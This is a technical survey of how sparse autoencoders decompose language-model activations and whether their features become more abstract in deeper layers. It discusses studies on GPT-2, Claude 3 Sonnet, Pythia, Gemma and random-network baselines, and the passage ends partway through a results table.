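# Sparse autoencoders and abstract concepts across the layers of language models

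## How sparse autoencoders work and what "abstract" can mean

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to split a language model's internal activity into parts that a person can describe. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and the individual numbers rarely mean much. An SAE rewrites each list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large set called a dictionary. Some features respond to one word, such as the name "Robert". Others respond to a class of words, such as male first names, or to a theme, such as family ties.

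Many researchers expect features for classes and themes to become more common in a model's later layers. Whether they do depends partly on how an SAE learns its features and partly on what "abstract" means, which varies considerably between papers.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that many of these studies still use, each vector has 768 numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, of which GPT-2 Small has 12.

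Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that in "her brother Robert" the vector at "Robert" can pick up something from "brother". The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both components add their output to the existing vector and leave the old content in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step in a form that amounts to this:

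vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

So the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) is the usual reference for this view of a transformer.

The sum gives some reason to expect a link between depth and abstractness. Information about other words can reach a position only through attention, so features that depend on context cannot appear until attention has brought that information in. But the token's own identity is in the stream from the start, and later layers need not erase it, so a feature for "Robert" could appear at any layer.

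### Why researchers stopped at directions and not neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that in large language models, few neurons (single units in the MLP) respond to just one recognisable thing, and most respond to unrelated mixtures of inputs. This makes it hard to find concepts by looking at individual neurons. The paper proposed that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the vector space that involves many neurons, and called this superposition.

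Their demonstration used a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Directions in a pentagon overlap, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. This interference is tolerable only because the features are seldom active together. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

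If real models work this way, the concept "Robert" is a direction, and finding it means separating it from the concepts it overlaps with. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large models a hypothesis, because neurons can mix concepts even in a network with enough neurons to represent each one separately.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a model's activation vector into a much longer list with one number per feature, nearly all of them zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took as their baseline, the two steps are

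z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation vector, z the list of feature activations and x̂ the rebuilt vector. E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is one feature's decoder direction: the vector that the feature contributes when it is active. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

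loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how strongly training pushes activations towards zero. This penalty also shrinks the activations that should stay on.

The TopK variant avoids the problem by keeping the k largest activations, setting the rest to zero, and training on the squared error alone. Gao and colleagues used it to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. Values of k from 32 to 150 are common.

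To illustrate the steps with invented features, suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, the dictionary has six features, and k is 2. Let x = (3, 0.1, 2) on the token "Robert" in "her brother Robert". To keep the arithmetic short, we set the offsets to zero, and the encoder scores each feature by multiplying x by the feature's direction entry by entry and adding the results.

| Feature | Decoder direction | Score | Kept? |
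|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Robert" | (1, 0, 0) | 3.00 | yes |
| Family ties | (0, 0, 1) | 2.00 | yes |
| Male first names | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.88 | no |
| Formal titles | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 1.28 | no |
| Full stops | (0, 1, 0) | 0.10 | no |
| Computer code | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −1.72 | no |

The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 2), with a squared error of 0.01. Keeping all five positive scores would give roughly (4.13, 2.63, 2.77) and a squared error above 8, because the directions overlap and the sum includes the same content several times.

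"Male first names" stayed off in this example, although Robert is a male first name, because the narrower feature had already supplied what the reconstruction needed. Trained dictionaries show a related fault, absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one. Neither loss measures meaning. A feature survives training if it helps to rebuild vectors from few active features, so a dictionary can lack an abstract feature even where the model represents the category.

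### How a feature gets its label

Training an SAE produces features that are numbered but not named. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish a feature, which is a number that the SAE computes, from a concept, which is a quality that a person can put into words. Someone has to match the two, usually by collecting the passages on which a feature is most active and looking for what those passages share.

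When there are millions of features, researchers use another language model to describe them, which they call automated interpretation. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they showed a model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description. They put the cost at $200 per million features. Labels based on only the strongest examples were narrow and missed much of the feature's weaker activity, while labels based on examples across the whole range of strengths were sometimes too broad to be useful.

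They then tested each label by having a model use it to predict where the feature would fire. In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and picks those that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. Suppose a feature fires on "Robert" only in talk about families, but its label is just "the name Robert". The label would do well on fuzzing, where recognizing the name is enough, and worse on detection, where the scorer would also pick passages that mention a Robert in other contexts. Fuzzing scores had a somewhat higher rank correlation with human ratings of the labels (0.69, against 0.59 for detection).

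Machine-written labels for the same feature can differ in how abstract they make it seem. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, lists one from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small with two such labels, "male first names" and mentions of the name "Bruce". The feature makes tokens such as "Willis", "Wayne", "Banner" and "Almighty" more likely, which is fairly strong evidence for the "Bruce" label. A feature at layer 2 of the same model is labelled both "male first names" and "the name 'Jude'". Labels do often match. Three different models described a feature in layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 9B as references to family relationships, in slightly different words.

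Scoring does not reliably catch labels that are too broad. For each feature, the detection test in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses four passages that activate the feature and ten chosen at random. The label "male first names" fits every passage about Bruce and loses points only when a random passage mentions another man. Gao and colleagues give a real example, in which the label "stop" scored high for a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". Such errors make features look more general than they are.

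### Five things "abstract" can mean

A feature may count as abstract because it is **not tied to one token**. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) measures this with token entropy, which is how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. A feature that fires only on "Robert" scores 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight names scores 3 bits. The paper acknowledges that token entropy does not measure abstractness directly. A feature for assorted punctuation marks, for instance, would also score high without being abstract.

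"Abstract" can also mean **depending on wide context**. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, calculate how much a small change to the input vector at each position would change the feature's activation. They convert those influences into shares that add up to one and take the entropy of the shares. Over a window of 128 tokens, the result ranges from 0 bits, when a single position has all the influence, to 7 bits, when every position has the same influence. A "Robert" feature should score near the bottom of that range, and a feature for a long passage about someone's relatives should score much higher. A feature's label is a poor guide to how much context the feature uses. In work on an image model, *Beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a feature labelled "dog", which might depend on the whole animal or mostly on a patch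 of fur. The text pipeline of Paulo and colleagues has a related limitation, since its 32-token passages are too short for features that depend on long stretches of text. They left those features for later work.

A feature can also be abstract in the sense of **covering many instances of a category**. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) defines a concept-level feature this way, as one that activates across tokens related to a broader concept. A feature for male first names is a clear example. Other features cover narrower categories, such as one that Peng and colleagues list, from an SAE for speeches in the US Congress, which responds to people named Katie or Kathryn. A category feature need not depend on context. It could respond to each of a few hundred names regardless of the surrounding text, and it would then have high token entropy and low nonlocality.

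**Representing a relation or pattern** requires more than detecting a topic. A family-ties feature might be active on both "Robert is Henry's father" and "Henry is Robert's father" without distinguishing them. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out more generally, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, that we cannot tell from a list of active concepts which proposition they form. Some features do seem to depend on a role. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a small SAE for prompts like "When Mary and Robert went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to". For each of 16 names, at least one feature had a mean activation of 30 or more when the name was the recipient and 7 or less when it was the giver. Such a feature is specific to one name but also depends on that person's role. However, the activations came from the end of the prompt, where the recipient's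 name is also the word that should come next, so the feature may simply track the next word.

Finally, a feature may **still fire when text is paraphrased or translated**. Peng and colleagues show a Byzantine Empire feature that fires on English text, the French "l'empire d'Orient" and a Spanish phrase for the eastern Roman emperor. Shared spelling can't explain all of these responses. Translation is a much weaker test for names, because "Robert" is spelled the same in French. A family-ties feature would have to respond to "brother", "frère" and "my parents' other son", the last of which is probably the hardest.

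### Depth is a separate quantity

Depth is a layer number and abstractness is any of the five properties above, so the definitions don't require abstractness to increase with depth. In GPT-2 Small, whose layers run from 0 to 11, Neuronpedia has a feature for the name "Robert" in the residual stream entering layer 11 and a feature for family relationships and lineage in the stream entering layer 4. Two hand-picked features can't refute a trend, but they show that knowing a feature's layer isn't enough to judge how abstract the feature is without examining it.

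The late-layer "Robert" feature also suggests why the trend might change near the end of a model. It makes tokens such as "Mueller", "Byrd" and "Burns" more likely, which are surnames of well-known Roberts. The last layers have to produce a next word, so features there may be about words again. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares the directions of features with the model's vectors for tokens. The match with input tokens is high in early layers and falls with depth, while the match with output tokens starts near zero and rises. Gao and colleagues had the same concern when they chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, which was late enough to hold many features but came before the model specialises in predicting the next token.

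A feature's effect on the output does not show that the feature is abstract. Lin and colleagues give the example of a feature that, when amplified, makes a model go back over its reasoning. The feature might represent uncertainty, or it might just raise the probability of the word "Wait".

To show a link between depth and abstraction, researchers have to pick a sense of "abstract", measure it on many features at every depth and look at the trend. Lin and colleagues did this for context width in the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Average nonlocality rose through the early layers and levelled off around layers 13 to 16, and other models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families showed the same pattern. They call this "suggestive, although not conclusive" evidence that later layers handle more contextual and semantic information. That seems about right, since a feature can draw on a wide stretch of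 text without representing any category or relation in it.

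## What people see when they inspect features at different depths

When researchers read features' labels and the passages that activate them at several layers, they tend to find words and punctuation in early layers and themes or writing styles in later ones. This pattern is easy to overinterpret because the features people inspect are rarely a representative sample, and the passages they read are usually the ones that activate each feature most strongly.

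### Abstract features in the middle of a large model

The best-known examples come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model in early 2024. The team's previous SAE paper had studied a one-layer model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet.

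"Scaling Monosemanticity" examines features in the residual stream, partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute. The researchers chose the middle of the model because they thought it likely to contain "interesting, abstract features". The study therefore assumed a link between depth and abstraction rather than demonstrating one. The paper mentions preliminary work on other layers but doesn't compare them, so its examples only show what one depth contains.

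One feature in the largest dictionary fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues tested it on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. It was the most active feature on average in every example they show. It also fires on images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. This is good evidence that the feature doesn't depend on spelling. It is abstract in that it works across languages, but it still represents a single object rather than a category.

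Other features respond both to instances of an idea and to discussion of it. One fires on code with security flaws, general discussion of such flaws, and images of people getting past security measures. Another, for backdoors (hidden ways into a computer system), fires on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. This breadth makes the features harder to use, because we can't tell from an active "security flaw" feature whether the model is reading flawed code or an article about it.

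The most careful inspection in "Scaling Monosemanticity" was of a feature for errors in code. It fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. To test whether it responded only to Python errors, the researchers made the same mistake in C and Scheme, and it fired there too. To test whether it detected typos in general, they put "rihgt" into a sentence of street directions, and it did not fire. It did fire on correctly spelled code that divides by zero. Checking where a feature does not fire is much more informative than collecting more examples where it does. This was the only code feature they found that spans very different programming languages. Some of the others carried over from Python to Java, which is similar, but not to Haskell, which is different.

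Templeton and colleagues chose these features themselves. They picked the first four in the paper, including the bridge, for being easy to interpret, and warn that these are not representative. To find others, they wrote prompts about a topic, looked at which features fired, and often discarded those that also fired on contrasting prompts. They needed to filter because the strongest features on a prompt often tracked syntax, punctuation or particular words, even in a layer they had picked for its abstract features. For example, they gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone. Leaving aside features for the start of the text, the most active feature on average was for wanting time to oneself, but the next two were for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone".

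The researchers examined some features at random, reading 50 features and 50 neurons by hand and having Claude 3 Opus label and score 100 of each. The features were clearly easier to interpret than the neurons, but this doesn't show how many were abstract, since a feature for commas is very easy to interpret.

### Reading labels layer by layer

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) compared layers in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. They used Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model with 16 layers, and trained SAEs with about 131,000 features for each layer's MLP output. To find features specific to one of 15 languages, they kept a feature only if it fired on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the text samples in one language, and if its firing rate in every other language was less than half as high. Of about two million features,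 540 passed. GPT-4.1 then labelled each one from the 40 examples that activated it most strongly.

The English features follow the expected sequence. Andrylie and colleagues also traced one sentence through the model. It was about the songwriter and guitarist of the band Brothers Past.

| Layers | What the English labels describe | What fired on the sentence about the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | Punctuation, function words, parts of words, common short phrases | Words such as "has", "the" and "for", and commas |
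| 4 and 8 | Phrases and clauses that express an action, state or relationship, and some idioms | Common word combinations and multi-word segments |
| 15 | Lists, formal and conversational styles, the flow of dialogue | Almost the whole sentence |

Layer 15 has one feature for conversation and storytelling, and another for formal or factual writing. If the labels are right, these are abstract features, because a style of writing doesn't depend on any one word.

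The labels give some reason for doubt. The formal-writing label lists numbers, dates, conjunctions, prepositions, punctuation and proper nouns, and several of these also appear in the descriptions of layers 0 and 2. The feature might respond to commas only in formal text, or it might respond to commas in any text, and they are frequent in the formal passages that GPT-4.1 saw. Reading more of the top examples wouldn't show which is true. That would take a test like the street-directions one, with the same punctuation in casual text.

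Andrylie and colleagues also say that many patterns from the early layers persist in later ones, and that they chose to describe what is new at each depth. This is a reasonable way to summarise 540 labels, but it guarantees some appearance of progress. For example, a layer that kept all its punctuation features and gained a few for style would be described as a layer about style.

They report a similar but less tidy progression in the other 14 languages. The Spanish features in layers 11 and 13 are still largely about function words, verb forms and phrase structure. The Russian features in layers 13 to 15 still track parts of words, while one in layer 10 already responds to named people and places. Thai fits the pattern better, with word parts and syllables early on and labels about cause and time in the last third of the model.

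The filter matters even more than the choice of what to describe. A feature for weddings or legal disputes would almost never fire in 98% of a language's samples, so the filter removes nearly all features for particular topics and situations. The remaining features are active nearly all the time in one language. We can learn something from them about how the model processes that language, but they are a poor basis for judging what most features at a given depth are like.

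In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) labelled every feature in one dictionary instead of a filtered subset. The dictionary was a 36,864-feature SAE for layer 27 of SmolLM2, a small open model with 30 layers. They had GPT5-mini describe each feature from its 16 strongest contexts, then grouped the labels by similarity on an interactive map. Even this late in the model, they found groups of features for sentence endings, dashes, bullet points, arrows and the names of keyboard keys. They don't say what share of the dictionary these groups make up, and someone who inspected only these groups could conclude that late layers mainly represent typography.

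### Counting features at every layer

Two studies went further than description and counted features at different depths, both with small models trained on narrow data.

Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained an eight-layer model on 37 novels by ten women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters. They trained one TopK SAE per layer (k = 50). To inspect the features, they wrote 665 short prompts rather than reading whatever activated the features. They marked each prompt with any of 11 themes that applied: female, male, family, marriage, wealth, emotion, love, scandal, duty, class and society. "His wife", for instance, counts as marriage, female and male.

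They kept a feature if its activation went above 5.0 and it fired on 5 to 150 of the prompts. They gave each remaining feature the theme it matched best, and a second theme if that match was also strong. They measured the match by average precision, which is 1 when a feature ranks every prompt with the theme above every prompt without it. A random ranking scores roughly the share of prompts that have the theme.

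| Layer | Features in the SAE | Features kept | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,688 | 4 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 2,688 | 9 | 0.265 |
| 3 | 3,584 | 20 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 3,584 | 34 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 3,584 | 62 | 0.238 |
| 6 | 4,480 | 105 | 0.228 |
| 7 | 4,480 | 147 | 0.223 |
| 8 | 4,480 | 142 | 0.222 |

The number of theme features rises from 4 to a peak of 147. In layer 1 the few theme features centre on "female". By layer 4 a cluster has formed around gender, family and marriage, with some links to wealth, scandal and society. In layer 8 marriage connects that cluster to wealth and society, while marriage's link to love stays weak. Mahran and Simbeck point out that this fits how literary scholars describe marriage in these novels, often as more of an economic arrangement than a romantic one.

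Several parts of the method also raise the count in deeper layers, so the rise supports the trend less strongly than it appears to. The dictionaries get larger with depth because Mahran and Simbeck expected deeper layers to hold more abstract content. That alone can't explain the rise, since the dictionaries grow by two-thirds and the count by a factor of more than 30. The fixed threshold of 5.0 is probably the bigger problem. The SAEs' squared reconstruction error grows thirteenfold from layer 1 to layer 8, while the direction of the rebuilt vectors becomes somewhat more accurate, most likely because the vectors themselves are longer in later layers. If so, more features would pass 5.0 even if they were no more thematic.

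The matches don't improve with depth either. Mean average precision peaks at layer 2 and then falls slightly, and later features are more likely to mix two themes. Some of the cleanest features are for "male". The best, in layer 6, scores 0.74, but one in layer 2 already scores 0.56. Either could be responding only to words like "his", because the prompts are too short to separate a theme from the words that usually signal it.

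Mahran and Simbeck looked at about 30,000 features and kept 523. They chose the themes and acknowledge that others, such as religion or politics, might have given different results. Because each remaining feature is assigned its best match out of 11, even one with no real connection to gender or marriage is likely to get a theme.

Medical records make the comparison simpler because there are far fewer possible tokens. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studies a model that reads a patient's history as a list of events. Each event is one token, such as a diagnosis, a drug or a laboratory result in a certain range, and the version trained on outpatient records has only 220 token types. The researchers trained SAEs with 3,072 features at ten points in the model, from layer 0 (the input) to layer 9 (the output), and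 compared the features at layers 0 and 6.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that fire on only one token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features that stay within one clinical category | 85.3% | 4.4% |

These figures describe whole dictionaries, so nobody picked the features to make a point. They are the clearest evidence here that features become broader with depth. Some of the change is almost inevitable, though, because layer 0 comes before any attention. The comparison also covers only two depths, so we can't tell whether features become narrower again near the output.

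A feature that fires on more types of token is not necessarily more abstract. It could reach thirty types, about a seventh of the vocabulary, by firing weakly on many unrelated events. At layer 6, 92.2% of features had most of their activity in one clinical category, which is some evidence against this. But categories such as "laboratory result" and "medication" are so broad that a feature could still fire on many unrelated events within one of them.

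Sainsbury and colleagues also describe individual features from layer 6, using records from hospital patients. One fires on benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which doctors often give together to patients on ventilators. It looks like a concept for sedation in intensive care, which no single token could express. But they picked their examples from features with high category scores, and they advise readers to treat them as illustrations because most features changed when they retrained the SAE. Another of their examples, a layer-6 feature from the outpatient records, responds mainly to a normal sodium result, so it seems about as specific as anything in layer 0.

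### What the strongest examples leave out

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations for each of their first four features matched the feature's description. Strong activations matched closely and weak ones less so. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, which are at least related. A feature for transport infrastructure, such as tunnels and ferries, fires weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for certain parts. The researchers suggest that weak activations might represent related ideas or low confidence, or might be a fault of the SAE. They also argue, reasonably, that strong activations matter most for the model's behaviour, but the number of different things a feature responds to depends heavily on the weak ones.

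The labels in the multilingual study also miss many cases where features are active. When a second model used them to predict where features would fire, its predictions were right 85% of the time, but it found only 64% of the cases where the features were active. Andrylie and colleagues attribute the missed cases to their use of top examples for the labels.

Their Korean features show how misleading the result can be. Two of them, in layers 10 and 12, have labels about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and Andrylie and colleagues present them as features for Korean history and culture. But to pass the filter, a feature had to fire in at least 98% of a language's samples, which came from general collections of text. Very few of those samples can have mentioned Sejong, so these features must respond to Korean text much more widely, and text about him only activates them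 most strongly. A feature in layer 8 passed the filter as a Japanese feature, yet some of its strongest activations are on parts of Bulgarian words.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler marked the active token in each passage with double angle brackets before showing it to GPT5-mini. Several of the resulting feature labels mention the brackets as if they were part of what the feature detects. In at least some of these cases, GPT5-mini seems to have described the marking instead of the passage.

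The features people find also depend on the size of the dictionary. In the smallest of the three Claude dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues found a single feature for San Francisco. It corresponds to two features in the middle dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the largest, though all three dictionaries come from the same layer of the same model. Someone who compared a small dictionary from a late layer with a large one from an early layer could therefore find a difference in abstraction caused by dictionary size rather than depth.

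Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in their largest dictionary. Concepts rare in the training data were the most likely to be missing. Abstract concepts in early layers could be missing from a dictionary in the same way.

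## How many different words a feature responds to, in trained and random networks

The study of patient records counted the different tokens that activate a feature. This is a crude measure of breadth, because a token that barely activates the feature counts as much as one that activates it strongly. Token entropy weights each token by its share of the activation. Heap and colleagues measured it in trained language models and in copies with random weights. A random network has learned nothing about family ties or medicine, so if its features look as abstract as a trained model's, the appearance must come from the text, the SAE or the labels.

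### How to calculate token entropy

To find a feature's token entropy, add up its activation on each token, divide by the total so that the shares sum to one, and take the entropy of the shares:

p(t) = activation on token t / activation on all tokens

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

| Where the activation falls | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All on "Robert" | 1 × 0 | 0 bits |
| Half on "Robert", a quarter on "Henry", an eighth each on "James" and "Louis" | ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + 2 × ⅛ × 3 | 1.75 bits |
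| Evenly on eight male names | 8 × ⅛ × 3 | 3 bits |
| Evenly on eight unrelated words | 8 × ⅛ × 3 | 3 bits |

Eight synonyms would also score 3 bits. The formula contains only the shares, so it doesn't distinguish a coherent category from a random assortment. It also leaves out context, so a feature that fires on "Robert" only in talk about families scores 0, the same as one that fires on every "Robert". Because "brother" and "Brother" are different tokens, a feature for a single word can score above 0.

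Heap and colleagues add up the activation only over the passages that activate a feature most strongly, the same ones the labelling model reads. This leaves out weak activity, which often covers a wider range of words. The values they list for example features are all below 1, so they have probably rescaled the measure to run from 0 to 1, though they don't state this. Comparisons between layers still make sense on that scale.

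### Trained models, random copies and noise

Heap and colleagues tested models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models for research. They compared five versions of each model.

| Version | Weights in the layers | Starting vector for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, token vectors kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned weight matrix | Learned |
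| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned weight matrix | Random, but the same every time the token appears |
| Initial weights | The model's own weights before any training | Random, but the same every time the token appears |
| Noise control | Learned | A new random vector every time the token appears |

The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 32 features active at a time and 64 features per dimension of the stream, or about 262,000 per layer in the largest model. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens, covering every layer of the smallest models and every fourth layer of the largest. From each SAE, they drew 100 features at random and had Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, label them and take the fuzzing test, which involves judging whether a feature fires on the marked tokens. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is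 perfect.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and its random copies overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Random copies of the smallest model scored noticeably lower than the trained version, and earlier Anthropic work on a one-layer model also found a clear gap. So the test seems to separate trained from random networks less well as models grow. Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suspect that features become more specific in larger SAEs, which makes the test easier.

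The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained networks about equally well in many settings. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text didn't change the overall results. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers also tried a tiny SAE with two features per dimension and four features active at a time. It reconstructed activations much less accurately, but its interpretation scores were similar to those of the full-sized SAEs. A high average interpretation score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

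Individual features help explain the scores. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model with its initial weights, a feature at layer 12 fires on "trainers", whether the word means tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes. In a random copy, a feature at layer 20 fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label wrongly describes an abstract-sounding category, nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something.

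Such labels can even score well. At layer 12 of a random copy, a feature that responds almost entirely to the word "hand" has a label about body parts and objects held in the hand, although three of the feature's five example passages contain the phrase "on the other hand". The label still scored 0.92, presumably because a scorer who is thinking about hands will pick the right token. The label for "stop" had the same fault, but this feature comes from a network that contains no information about meaning.

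### Entropy rises with depth only in the trained models

Token entropy did differ between the trained models and their random copies. It rose through the layers in the trained models, while in the random copies it was usually lower and didn't rise. Heap and colleagues also print two randomly chosen features for each layer they studied in the largest model, which give an idea of the size of the change.

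| Layer | Entropy of two features, trained model | Entropy of two features, noise control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.56, 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.10, 0.23 | 0.57, 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.06, 0.10 | 0.48, 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.16, 0.44 | 0.52, 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.41, 0.54 | 0.55, 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.45, 0.52 |
| 24 | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.50, 0.61 |
| 28 | 0.42, 0.48 | 0.46, 0.47 |

In the random copy that kept its token vectors, the corresponding features from layers 0 to 12 have entropies from 0.03 to 0.37, and the two lowest are in layer 12. Two features per layer are too few to tell whether entropy falls again near the output. But the overall trend is based on 100 features per SAE, and is good evidence that training, not just the transformer's design, makes deeper features respond to more kinds of token.

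It is harder to tell whether those features are more abstract, because high entropy can mean either that a feature covers a category or that it has no pattern at all. The noise control has high entropy at every depth. In that control, two appearances of "Robert" get unrelated vectors, so no feature can learn to recognise the word. Each feature fires at more or less arbitrary places in the text, whatever tokens are there. Llama's explanations of these features did little more than list prepositions, articles and punctuation, which are common everywhere.

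This matters for the trained model too, because its later layers reach about the same entropy as noise. The example with the highest entropy, at layer 24, has a vague label about word endings and a fuzzing score of only 0.70. Some of the rise with depth could come from features that are messier rather than more abstract. Another problem is that a feature at layer 28 has an entropy of 0.42 even though all its example passages name Procter & Gamble, probably because the company's name is several tokens long.

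Features in late layers that help determine the next word could also raise the average. A feature that promotes "the" might fire on "in", "of", "under" and dozens of other words that often come before it. It would have high token entropy even though it promotes only one word.

Looking at entropy and interpretation scores together avoids some of these problems. Heap and colleagues plotted one against the other for the largest model. In the random copies, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its label clearly tended to predict its activity. This pattern was weaker in the trained model, where some features had both high entropy and accurate labels. For example, a feature at layer 20 fires on parts of the surnames of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and other actresses. It has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90, although its label mentions only surnames. Features like this are much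 better evidence of abstraction than a rise in average entropy, and neither the random copies nor the noise control had them.

### Why random networks have readable features

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores of random networks, and leave open which matters more. One is that text is already sparse, in that any given word or idea is absent most of the time, and random layers preserve this. Suppose a vector x is a sum of a few active features, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

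Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so the same few features are active. An SAE can find them in their new directions even if the network has learned nothing. The noise in the researchers' version of this equation doesn't change the argument.

This proof covers only matrix multiplication, but a real MLP also has a nonlinear step. The paper examines the effect of that step with a toy model that has three sparse features in two dimensions. When plotted, the data forms arms along the features' directions. After 10,000 points passed through a random two-layer MLP, the arms remained, with fewer points between them.

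That result suggested the other explanation, that random networks add sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues tested this on data built from 512 invented features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at once, and on random noise for comparison. Before the data passed through a random MLP, SAEs needed far fewer active features to rebuild the structured data than to rebuild the noise. Afterward, the difference was small. Word vectors from GloVe, an older method for representing words, also became easier to rebuild from a few active features after passing through a random MLP, and so did noise with the same mean and variance.

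Added sparsity alone probably can't explain the interpretation scores. The noise control also passed through a network, though a trained one, and its features were still unreadable. The random copies have a consistent vector for each token, which the control lacks. That is enough for an SAE to learn a feature for "trainers" or "Stark", and most of the random networks' features seem to be of this kind.

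This explanation would also fit an earlier study of chess models, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way words are. An SAE would then find less structure in a random network that only passes on its input.

Readable features from random networks may also be less repeatable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that SAEs trained on a random version of GPT-2 could reach high detection scores, but SAEs trained from a different random seed did not recover the same features.

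### Partly random SAEs on a trained model

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the SAE as usual. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. If SAEs work by discovering the model's features, the restricted SAEs should do much worse than normally trained ones.

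One of the three baselines fixed the decoder directions at random values. Another fixed the encoder weights, so training could change only the decoder and the thresholds at which features fire. The third let each decoder direction move, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The main tests used sparse autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and about 160 active at a time. The results below are for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token.

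| SAE | Share of variance rebuilt | Accuracy of the best single feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
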